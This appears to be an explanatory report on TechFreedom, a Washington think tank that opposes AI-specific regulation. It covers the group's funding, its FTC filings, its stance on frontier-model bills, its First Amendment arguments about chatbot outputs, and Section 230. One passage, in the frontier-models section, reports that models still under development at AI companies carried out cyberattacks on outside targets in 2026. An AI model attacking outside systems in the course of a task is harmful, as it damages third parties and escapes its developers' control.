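# TechFreedom and its opposition to AI regulation

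## What is TechFreedom, and how does it want AI governed?

TechFreedom is a small nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on technology law. It argues from free-market and free-speech principles, describes itself as nonpartisan, and opposes most rules written specifically for artificial intelligence. It takes part in disputes over such rules in Congress, state legislatures, federal agencies and the courts. In a December 2025 hiring notice, TechFreedom (2025) called its people "dynamists" who embrace "a world of continuous invention, discovery, and entrepreneurship".

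Berin Szóka, a lawyer, founded TechFreedom in 2010 and is its president. According to his Lawfare contributor biography, *Berin Szóka*, he had practised telecommunications and internet law at two firms and then run the Center for Internet Freedom at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a market-oriented think tank that closed in 2010. *TechFreedom*, a profile in InfluenceWatch's database of advocacy groups, describes him as a frequent critic of Donald Trump. In March 2020 he stepped down temporarily, days after a tweet about Trump and COVID-19 for which he later apologised. He now works from Europe and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Berin Szóka*, is writing a doctoral thesis on the far right's campaign against content moderation.

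Lawyers do most of TechFreedom's AI work. Andy Jung, associate counsel, speaks for most of the filings on AI, and James Dunstan, senior counsel, covers communications law. The group's 2022 tax filing also lists Corbin Barthold as internet counsel and Ari Cohn, who has since left, as free speech counsel. They usually submit written legal comments when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for views. TechFreedom also lists Senate testimony on AI and elections, letters on pending bills, webinars and podcast episodes on AI policy. It also files amicus briefs, which are legal arguments submitted by someone who is not a party to the case. In December 2025, one such brief urged an Ohio appeals court to hold that Google's search engine is not a common carrier, meaning a business that must serve everyone alike.

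TechFreedom has a modest budget and shrinking reserves. Tax data in ProPublica's *Techfreedom* show that it raised $1.46 million in 2024, all from contributions, and spent $1.70 million. It was the third deficit in a row, and net assets fell from about $636,000 at the end of 2021 to $103,000 three years later. The donors are harder to establish. Cause IQ's *TechFreedom*, which is compiled from charity filings, lists $250,000 from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, $50,000 from the cable industry's association NCTA, and $40,000 from Stand Together, part of Charles Koch's philanthropic network. The NetChoice grant equals about a sixth of a recent year's revenue. InfluenceWatch adds that Google has named TechFreedom among the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy team, though without a figure. Companies with a direct stake in AI rules therefore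 help pay for TechFreedom's work, which is a reason to check its arguments closely but doesn't settle whether they are right.

### Enforcing the law that exists

TechFreedom set out its general position in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked the public what should go into a federal AI Action Plan. It answered that the plan should begin by correcting the mistaken belief that AI is unregulated. "AI is already regulated," Jung said in the statement issued with the comments. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether a clerk or a model rejected the applicant, and fraud is illegal whether a person or a model wrote the email. TechFreedom therefore wants agencies such as the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices across most of the economy, to use the powers they have before anyone creates new ones. Jung's argument for this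 existing-law approach was that existing laws "already address most policy concerns related to AI".

In 1996 the judge Frank Easterbrook argued that cyberspace no more needed its own body of law than horses did, since the general rules on sales, injuries and contracts already covered horses well. TechFreedom borrows the comparison for AI. The group does not oppose all regulation, and has told the White House so explicitly. It argues that existing law can handle most concerns about AI, and the qualifier "most" matters because the case for new law has always been strongest for the rest.

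TechFreedom wants agencies to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what closed models or other technologies already pose, and to count marginal benefits in the same way. Anyone can download, run and modify an open model's trained parameters, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's servers and users reach it through an app or a paid connection. Once an open model is released, the developer cannot recall it or cut off a user who abuses it.

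An invented case shows how the comparison works. Suppose fraudsters already post 100,000 fake product reviews a month, using closed writing tools and hired writers. A developer then releases an open model that writes reviews equally well, and the fraudsters use it for 60,000 fakes a month. An official who looks only at the model sees 60,000 harms. But the fraudsters would have produced 55,000 of those anyway by other means, and the monthly total has risen only to 105,000. The marginal risk is the difference between the two totals:

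105,000 − 100,000 = 5,000 fake reviews a month.

The official weighs that against the benefits the open model adds, such as free use by small firms or the chance for researchers to inspect it. A rule that restricted only the open model would prevent at most 5,000 fakes and would eliminate all of those benefits.

The same method can give the opposite answer for a different harm. Suppose closed models reliably refuse to help with a dangerous step in making a pathogen, while anyone can strip the refusals out of an equally capable open model. Then the baseline is low and nearly all of the risk is marginal. So the framework is less permissive than its use by opponents of regulation might suggest, but its answer depends heavily on the baseline. If officials compare each new open model with the last one, small increases can add up to a large risk that no single comparison caught. And for rare disasters,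 nobody has a count like the one I just made up for fake reviews.

### The unfairness test and the Rite Aid case

Existing law can govern AI only if people know what it requires. TechFreedom addressed this problem in October 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which federal rules were holding AI back. Half of its reply, *Request for Information* (Dunstan, Szóka and Jung, 2025), argues that the Federal Communications Commission lacks the authority to override state AI laws. The other half concerns the FTC and is more critical of how existing law works than the slogan "AI is already regulated" would suggest.

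Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Deception is the easier half: a claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. The FTC has used it against a company that said its AI scanner would detect all weapons, and against another that sold "the world's first robot lawyer". Unfairness has a statutory test in three parts, and a practice must meet all of them:

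- the practice does consumers a substantial injury, or probably will;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves; and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, shows how the test works. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in its shops, and the FTC charged that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm that false matches were likely to do. The injury is that staff may follow, search or eject an innocent customer whom the system mistakes for a known shoplifter. Customers can hardly avoid this, because they have no way to tell that a camera has produced a false alert. Catching thieves benefits the shop and may help keep its prices down, but the complaint was about missing precautions, and a shop that takes reasonable precautions can keep much of the benefit while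 doing less harm.

Dunstan and his co-authors think the Rite Aid case offers little guidance. They point out that the FTC's press release referred to "artificial intelligence-based facial recognition technology", but the binding order never mentions AI or explains what the unfair use of AI was. This is one of their weaker points, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If the law needs no special category for AI, an order about facial recognition doesn't need the label. A retailer considering face-matching cameras can still learn a good deal from the case.

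Dunstan and colleagues make a stronger case about Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant with 43 uses, including drafting testimonials and reviews. The FTC alleged in 2024 that this feature was unfair because its only likely use was to produce fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. But almost any chatbot can write a plausible review, so developers need to know what separates a lawful general tool from an unlawful review generator. They find a few hints in the complaint (how little legitimate use the feature has, how much it produces, how authentic the text looks) but conclude that these do not amount to a rule anyone could follow. Two commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became the FTC's chairman, so developers could not assume that the agency still accepted its theory.

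Rytr settled, as had the company in every other FTC consumer protection case involving AI up to that point, according to the filing. This is the centre of TechFreedom's complaint. The FTC calls its settlements a "common law", but real common law develops when judges hear both sides, accept some theories, reject others and give reasons that bind later cases. A company usually settles to avoid cost and bad publicity, so its settlement is poor evidence that the FTC had the law right. Without such rulings, there are only a few complaints and consent orders, some statements, and blog posts, several of which the Trump administration deleted in 2025 without explanation. Anyone who wants the whole picture must read more than two hundred items tagged "artificial intelligence" on the agency's website.

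TechFreedom proposes procedural remedies. It wants the FTC to revive its old practice of issuing closing letters, which explain why it looked into a company and decided not to sue, so that firms can learn which practices are lawful as well as which are not. The FTC should also hold two public workshops, one on unfair AI practices and one on deceptive ones, and use the first to discuss the majority and dissenting opinions in Rytr. Then it should publish a draft policy statement with concrete examples, each tied to a case, take public comment and issue a final version.

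TechFreedom calls such a policy statement a second-best substitute for court decisions. It would not bind the FTC, and a new chairman could replace it. The precedent TechFreedom relies on is encouraging, though. The FTC once sent Congress a similar statement on unfairness in general, which drew principles from decided cases, and Congress later wrote its test into the statute. The bigger problem is that a statement about AI would have to draw instead on untested settlements, which TechFreedom says prove very little.

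The last proposal in the filing is a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes some rules for supervised experiments while keeping basic consumer protections. Fourteen states have a sandbox for at least one industry, and Utah has one for AI. TechFreedom endorses a federal version similar to the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. A company would apply for a waiver of a particular federal rule and explain why the likely benefits of its product outweigh the risks. It would then report regularly on how many consumers were using the product and how it was addressing the risks. The White House science office would oversee the scheme with the relevant agencies and report to Congress each year on benefits and harms. Applicants would also have to address the risk of unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5, which they cannot assess without the missing guidance on what that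 section prohibits.

### SB 1047, NIST and California's privacy agency

The best-known bill to which TechFreedom has applied this approach is California's Senate Bill 1047, from 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to take reasonable safeguards against catastrophic misuse, including the making of biological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks that kill many people or do at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire outside auditors. TechFreedom lists an August 2024 Reason article, *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, among its own work.

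The article objects mainly to the bill's treatment of "derivatives". A developer would have been answerable for copies of its model that other people had altered or combined with other software. A company with a closed model can watch what customers do with it, but one that publishes its parameters cannot, so the article argues that the prudent course would be to stop publishing. This is a serious point, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made it too. Other parts of the article overreach. It says the bill demanded "superhuman foresight", although the article itself describes the duty as taking reasonable safeguards. It treats "critical harms" as a vague catch-all, but the bill defined the term as the grave harms just listed and others of comparable severity. It also warns of damage to startups, but the bill dealt with the largest models and would have affected most startups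 only indirectly, by leaving them fewer open models to build on.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it for reasons that differed from TechFreedom's. In his veto message, quoted in a later analysis by the California State Assembly, Newsom called for "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors and objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He then convened a group of experts to develop a better framework, which suggests he did not think existing law was enough.

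A month after the article, TechFreedom applied the marginal-risk test to draft guidelines on AI safety from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards. NIST had drafted them under an executive order of President Biden. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had just recommended weighing the added risks and benefits of open models. In TechFreedom's *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, Jung argued that the NIST draft left out the benefits and told developers of open models to guard against misuse even where closed models posed similar risks. He asked NIST to at least reissue the draft and mark which practices applied to which kind of model. This narrow and reasonable request shows the existing-law approach at its most constructive, because it would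 have left the guidance in place.

In February 2025 the group filed comments with the California Privacy Protection Agency on proposed rules for automated decision-making technology, software that makes or shapes decisions about people. Two months later, TechFreedom's *Public Comment on Privacy Working Group Request for Information* (2025), sent to a committee of the US House of Representatives, discussed those rules again. Its notes also cite a newspaper article by Jung, "'Unregulated AI' is a myth", which describes how AI is already regulated, especially in California.

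### Frontier models and harm that comes first

Consumer protection ordinarily deals with harms such as fake reviews and false matches. With frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, the worry is that a single failure or misuse could do more damage than any later lawsuit could repair. TechFreedom does not appear to have published its own position on catastrophic risk or on SB 53, the law California passed in September 2025 in place of SB 1047.

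That silence is a pity, because SB 53 would have been a good test of TechFreedom's position. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The California State Assembly called an earlier version of the bill "very light-touch", which is nearly the phrase TechFreedom uses for what it wants.

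TechFreedom comes closest to stating a view in a letter it signed in May 2025 with eight other signatories, including NetChoice, opposing New York's RAISE Act. The version the state senate passed soon afterwards would require large developers to adopt a safety protocol, review it every year, and withhold any frontier model whose release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), calls this kind of regime "prophylactic". The signatories argue that developers improve models by testing and refining them quickly, and that checks before release would slow that work, favour large firms over small ones, and go out of date. They prefer targeted action against specific misuse, support for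 AI safety research, and enforcement of existing law.

They also compare liability for misuse by others to "holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road". The comparison does little to support their case, because carmakers must meet federal safety standards before they sell a car and must pay when a defect causes a crash, even though they do not pay for every accident. New York passed its law anyway, and the final version is close to California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, describe the differences as minor but meaningful.

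The main objection to the existing-law approach is that most of the law it relies on applies after someone has been hurt and wasn't written with frontier models in mind. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, a sponsor of the act argued that companies that skip safety steps reach the market first, which pressures careful companies to do the same, and that only a minimum standard for all of them removes that pressure. The threat of a later lawsuit partly offsets the pressure, but less so when the harm is rare, enormous and more than any company could pay for.

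The objection grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on outside targets, including the AI firm Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved were still in development or testing. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) conclude that the law must cover AI development as well as the product. Consumer protection law fits such cases poorly because nothing was sold or advertised, and often no consumer was involved. Laws against hacking generally require intent, and the companies had not meant to attack anyone. A marginal-risk test for released models does not apply to models that are still unreleased.

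TechFreedom could answer that existing law already lets the FTC act before harm occurs, because Section 5 covers practices "likely to cause" injury. But the Rytr case was roughly of that kind, brought against a tool for what its users would probably do with it, and TechFreedom's filing treats it as a warning about vague liability. The coalition letter does offer a reply on prevention in general, arguing that the burdens of rigid checks outweigh their demonstrated benefits. But it concerns rules for putting models on the market, and it predates the summer's attacks by more than a year.

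## Why does TechFreedom say the First Amendment protects AI outputs?

TechFreedom argues that most new AI rules are unnecessary because existing law is enough, and that many of them would be unconstitutional even if they did some good. Barthold (2026), the group's internet policy counsel, gave the fullest version of the constitutional argument in March 2026. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold argues that the First Amendment, which forbids American governments to abridge the freedom of speech, protects what chatbots write.

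If Barthold is right that a chatbot's output is speech, courts would apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict it because of its content. The government would have to prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would serve that interest, and most laws fail this test. If the output isn't speech, a legislature can regulate it about as freely as it regulates ordinary products. Barthold makes two arguments for First Amendment protection, either of which would be enough. One starts from the person who reads the output, and the other from the company that built the model.

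### The right to receive information

Barthold bases his argument on the rights of readers and does not claim that machines have rights. He relies on eight Supreme Court decisions that treat receiving information as protected by the First Amendment. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), the Court held that a town could not stop a Jehovah's Witness from taking leaflets door to door, because each householder was entitled to decide whether to accept one. *Thomas v. Collins* (1945) recognised workers' right to hear a union organiser, and *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) recognised a man's right to keep obscene films at home. Other cases include *Virginia State Pharmacy Board* (1976), on advertisements for drug prices, *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), on the removal of books from school libraries, and *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), on a ban on sex offenders using social media.

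*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) comes closest to the AI case. A federal law let the Postal Service hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who wanted his copy of the *Peking Review* without returning the postcard, challenged the law and won. The Court based its decision on the rights of the American addressee, so it did not matter whether the Chinese publisher had any. The same argument applies if the sender is a language model, because the state is still obstructing the reader's right to receive the material.

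Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to counter a possible argument from regulators that readers are still free to receive whatever remains after the state has regulated AI companies. In that case, a bookseller had been convicted over one obscene book. The Court reasoned that a seller who is liable for everything in the shop will stock only what he has checked, so the public will lose lawful books as well as unlawful ones. Barthold argues that an AI company under a vague duty to prevent bad answers would likewise make its model refuse many good ones.

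The clearest target of this argument is New York's S7263, a bill that would bar chatbots from giving substantive advice that amounts to practising law, medicine or another licensed profession. Barthold thinks it would cover explanations of a statute or a survey of treatment options, and would most hurt people who can't afford a professional. He would accept a narrower law against chatbots that falsely claim a licence or tell users not to bother with a doctor. The argument also leaves fraud and defamation law in place, because the Supreme Court has long allowed liability for both. In July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements made by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

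All eight decisions, however, involved human speakers. Barthold admits this, and that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone's right to speak. He replies with passages in which the justices value information for its own sake, whoever supplies it. But those passages also come from disputes about human communication, and taken literally they protect too much. A home blood-test kit gives its owner information, yet the owner's right to read the result surely doesn't stop a regulator from withdrawing an inaccurate kit. Barthold distinguishes chatbots from a coffee maker with a clock, which displays information only incidentally, but that distinction doesn't exclude the kit, whose only function is to inform. He could say instead that chatbots produce ideas and arguments, but then it matters again whether anyone is expressing them.

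### Editorial control

Barthold's other argument avoids that difficulty by treating the company as the speaker. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. A majority explained that a platform that selects, ranks and labels other people's posts is doing what a newspaper editor does, and that the First Amendment protects this work.

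Barthold argues that AI developers make similar choices. They pick the training data, and a model tends to reproduce the mix of views in that data. They set alignment objectives, meaning the behaviour that further training should produce, and they build guardrails that make the model refuse some requests. His best example is Google's Gemini, whose image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People were angry with Google because they took the pictures to reflect its opinions, and Google changed the system. The episode shows that a developer's views can come through in what a model produces, but it is weaker evidence about the millions of answers in which nobody could detect a view.

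Under this argument, the First Amendment would bar laws that dictate which viewpoints a developer trains on or require a model to give every side equal space. Barthold also uses it to oppose a general "duty of care" for AI services, because he regards a duty to be careful about words as a duty to censor. In his view, the state could still regulate a company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, forbid employers to use a model to discriminate, and enforce existing labour, privacy and antitrust law.

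*Moody* supports Barthold less firmly than he suggests. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had analysed them wrongly, so it did not need the passage on editing to reach its result. Barthold concedes this in a footnote, and fairly adds that a majority joined the passage to guide those courts. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, discussed this issue in a separate opinion. She reasoned that if a platform's staff decide to remove certain messages and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out a human choice. She also asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice at all when the owners simply ask a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", but she did not answer that question.

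### *Garcia* and the missing speaker

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with one of its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 the trial judge, Anne Conway, allowed the negligence and product liability claims to proceed, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She drew on Barrett's opinion and, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, faulted the company's lawyers for comparing chatbots with protected media without explaining how they were alike.

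That ruling was provisional and came early in the case, and half of it helps Barthold, because Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive the output (Branum, *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, 2026). No appeal court reviewed the ruling. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

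Several scholars go further than Conway. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model intends nothing by its words, so the words are not speech. They add that if there is no speech, users cannot have a right to receive it. Salib (2024) contends in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when ChatGPT produces a text. Another version of the argument, which Navaroli (2026) describes in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, requires "speech certainty", meaning that a speaker has to know what he said when he said it, and a developer doesn't know what its model will tell a particular user.

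Barthold replies that the law has never required so much. In *Hurley* (1995) the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade even though they had let in nearly everyone and had no single message. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, a librarian hasn't read every book on the shelves, and a photographer leaves most of the work to the camera. If judges had to measure how much human choice lay behind a work, they would end up asking whether an editor ran an article as a favour to a friend. Barthold would ask only whether the result is expressive, so long as people made choices at some point in producing it.

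He is right that a threshold for human choice would be hard to set, but the comparisons to Pollock and to a library are weaker than they seem. Pollock saw the finished canvas and decided to exhibit it, and the books in a library have human authors. With a chatbot, often nobody at the company reads the output before the user does, and the user may not endorse any of it.

Branum, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, has a more practical objection to the scholars. If the First Amendment protects only human expression, someone has to sort it from machine text across the internet, and no existing tool can show whether a person wrote or adopted a given passage. Governments and platforms would probably make people prove they are human instead, which would make it harder to speak anonymously. She thinks courts should ask whose rights a particular law burdens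 and whether the burden is justified. Her approach keeps most of what is valuable in Barthold's position without his confidence that nearly every current proposal must fail.

Later rulings in 2026 have not settled the matter. In August, Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block part of a California law that bars personalised feeds for minors without parental consent. According to AEI, a conservative think tank, he found that Google, Meta and TikTok had not shown that the feeds "reflect human editorial judgment". Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the decision for protecting platforms when they remove speech but not when they recommend it. Chatbots have something in common with both activities, since they respond to each user as a feed does but also follow rules their developers wrote. OpenAI has raised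 a First Amendment defence in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University. She was still contesting the defence in October, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The answer matters a great deal for AI safety. Salib starts from the premise that laws against AI-assisted bioterrorism or cyberattacks must limit what models may "say". If guardrails are editorial choices, a law that requires them restricts expression, and the state has to satisfy strict scrutiny. A narrow ban on instructions for making a pathogen might well pass. Barthold does not work through such a case. In a footnote, he considers a superhuman AI that wants to harm people and compares the worry to a Bond villain secretly taking over every newspaper. That comparison doesn't address the more ordinary danger that a person will ask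 a capable model for help with a weapon.

### Election deepfakes

Barthold does not address deepfake laws, because they concern how people use an output. TechFreedom had already taken up that subject in September 2023, when Ari Cohn, then its free speech counsel, testified about AI and elections to a Senate committee. He argued that the First Amendment protects even false political speech, and that voters should judge what is true in politics.

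TechFreedom made this argument in a May 2024 letter on the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. The bill would have banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money, with exceptions for news and satire. It is a content-based restriction on political speech, which courts protect more closely than any other kind. The Supreme Court has also refused to treat falsehood alone as a reason for punishment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against lying about military honours. A candidate libelled by a fake video can still sue for defamation, but a court will rarely decide the case before the vote.

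In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed a milder rule, which would have required broadcasters to announce on air when a political advertisement contained AI-generated content. TechFreedom filed comments that September. Barthold later argued in *AI + 1A* that, under the case law, the state may readily compel factual disclosures only where they concern a commercial transaction and prevent deception. A campaign advertisement is not a commercial transaction. But in *Citizens United* (2010), which Barthold cites for other purposes, the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that political advertisements name their sponsors. An AI label is harder to defend than the sponsorship requirement only because it would attach the same warning to a retouched background and a fabricated confession.

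### Minors and chatbots

Setzer's death and others like it led legislators to propose banning minors from using companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Minnesota and Virginia have considered such bans, as has Congress in the GUARD Act. TechFreedom opposed them in a Techdirt article, *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*, eleven days before it released Barthold's paper.

The paper relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that a state has no general power to shield children from ideas it thinks unsuitable, and that requiring a parent's consent does not make such a restriction constitutional. In 2025 the Court let Texas require proof of age for online pornography, but Barthold reads that ruling as covering only material that is obscene for minors.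 A teenager may use a companion chatbot for role play, religious discussion or comfort. A ban on minors' use removes all of these uses because some conversations go badly, and it also forces adults to prove their age.

Barthold's views on individual bills are more nuanced than the slogan against bans. He thinks a state could probably forbid chatbots from encouraging minors to kill themselves, and could require an age check when a chat becomes sexually explicit, to keep minors out. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and he concedes that this might survive strict scrutiny. He objects to the private lawsuits that enforce it, and to wording that would push companies to end the conversation, perhaps at the worst moment. Florida's SB 482, which failed, would have required a chatbot to remind a minor every hour that it was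 not human, which he calls overkill.

*Brown* may not support Barthold's argument as fully as he needs. A video game offers every player much the same scripted dialogue, whereas a companion chatbot can adapt to one lonely child for months. The Court struck down the California law partly because the state could not show that violent games cause harm. Legislators with better evidence about chatbots would have a stronger case. Barthold warns that a suicide after chatbot use does not prove the chatbot caused it, but he gives legislators little guidance on how much evidence would be enough.

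### Government definitions of bias, and Anthropic's lawsuit

The argument applies to TechFreedom's usual allies on the right as much as to the left. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and do not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Barthold thinks the order "just might be constitutional", because a government may control its own speech, including the models it deploys. If the same rule applied to everyone's chatbots, officials could decide which answers count as ideological. One president could require a model to call the 2020 election stolen, and the next could require it to draw Black Vikings. Barthold tells conservatives who want to strip companies of speech rights that Fox News is a company, and asks liberals to imagine Trump controlling what chatbots may discuss.

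Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested the limits of the government's freedom as a customer. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", while the company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Barthold and two colleagues argued for Anthropic's First Amendment claim in TechFreedom's podcast episode *AI and the First Amendment*.

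Barthold concedes that the government may choose the models it deploys, which complicates the question. If so, it may surely decline to buy a model whose limits it dislikes. But the department also excluded Claude from contractors' work on its systems. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the free-speech group filed with the Cato Institute and others but without TechFreedom, defended Claude's safeguards as protected design choices. On that view, the government can stop buying Claude but cannot punish its developer for those choices.

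The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin held in the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She did not believe that officials feared sabotage, because they kept negotiating with the company immediately after acting against it. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate designation under a broader statute by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term. Both courts were therefore judging the government's motive for acting against a company with its own opinions, which they could do without deciding whether Claude's outputs are speech.

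## Who does TechFreedom think should be liable for harm done with AI?

TechFreedom thinks that a person who uses an AI tool to do harm should be liable for it, and that the company behind the tool generally should not. It made this case most fully in December 2023, when it led a coalition against a Senate bill about AI and Section 230, the 1996 US statute that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. Opposing the bill does not require claiming that Section 230 protects chatbots.

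### How Section 230 works

Under Section 230, a court may not treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The term covers almost any online service, including Facebook, Google and Amazon. If a man libels his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but not Meta. The statute does not protect the man because he is an "information content provider", meaning anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. Meta would also be one, and would lose its protection, if it had helped him write the libel.

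Since a service can both host content and help create it, many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, describes how courts have applied this test. Roommates.com had immunity for what users wrote in an open text box about the flatmate they wanted, but not for search and email systems that filtered listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children, because the company had built the alleged discrimination into those systems. Google kept its immunity when a search result wrongly linked a man to a case of indecency with a child, since it had done little more than remove spaces and change the font of someone else's text. Accusearch, which paid researchers for confidential telephone records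 and sold them, lost its immunity.

The shield matters most at the start of a lawsuit. It lets a judge dismiss a claim before the parties exchange documents and question witnesses, which account for much of the cost. A service without it may still win, because the plaintiff has to prove libel, negligence or whatever else the claim alleges. But a small company may settle even a weak case because it can't afford to defend itself.

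### Is a chatbot's maker an information content provider?

Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, wrote Section 230, and both think it does not cover chatbot output. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes Cox's reasoning that the law protects a service only if it did not contribute to creating the content, so when someone challenges what ChatGPT wrote, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave a Senate committee a more detailed argument in March 2026. In *Learning From Section 230*, he argues that the company selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets its operating parameters, so the output is not the information of "another". He accepts that a site which only hosts posts its users wrote with AI may still be protected.

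Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued the opposite in a 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She wrote that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that it builds its answers from material other people published. Search engines do much the same when they generate snippets or complete queries, and courts had shielded both. But unlike a snippet, which repeats words from a page, a chatbot can invent a crime that appears on no page. According to the Daily Journal, the law professor Eugene Volokh has also noted that people rearrange words they have met elsewhere too, and that this doesn't excuse them when they libel someone.

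Miers has since changed her mind. She told Brown that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing", which makes the companies at least partial creators and means the existing immunity doesn't cover them. She now favours a new kind of immunity designed for generative AI. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also accepts that chatbot makers may be information content providers, though only in narrow cases.

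Volokh also objects that if a chatbot makes up a libel and its maker is immune, the victim has no recourse "against anyone". Section 230 normally protects the host, but the victim can still sue the author. Gray and Block give a physically dangerous example in *Beyond the Search Bar*. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, advised people to eat a small rock every day. The summary drew on a joke article in The Onion that an engineering software company had reposted. Neither The Onion nor the company had done anything wrong, because the advice became dangerous only when Google's model restated it without the joke. Extending Section 230's protection to such a case would separate that protection from the bargain that justified it.

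American courts had not settled whether Section 230 protects AI output by August 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) surveyed the rulings. In two cases about Meta's advertising tools, a federal court in California treated it as a question of fact whether AI that enhances or revises an ad contributes enough to lose that immunity. A Munich court held that an AI Overview that falsely tied two publishers to scams was Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *liability* archive. The answer in the United States will probably vary with the product, because a chatbot that quotes a web page accurately resembles a search engine far more than does a chatbot that composes a false biography.

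### The coalition against S. 1993

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) in June 2023. The bill would have denied online services Section 230's main protection against any claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service (AGORA, *A bill to waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act*, 2023). It defined generative AI as any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data.

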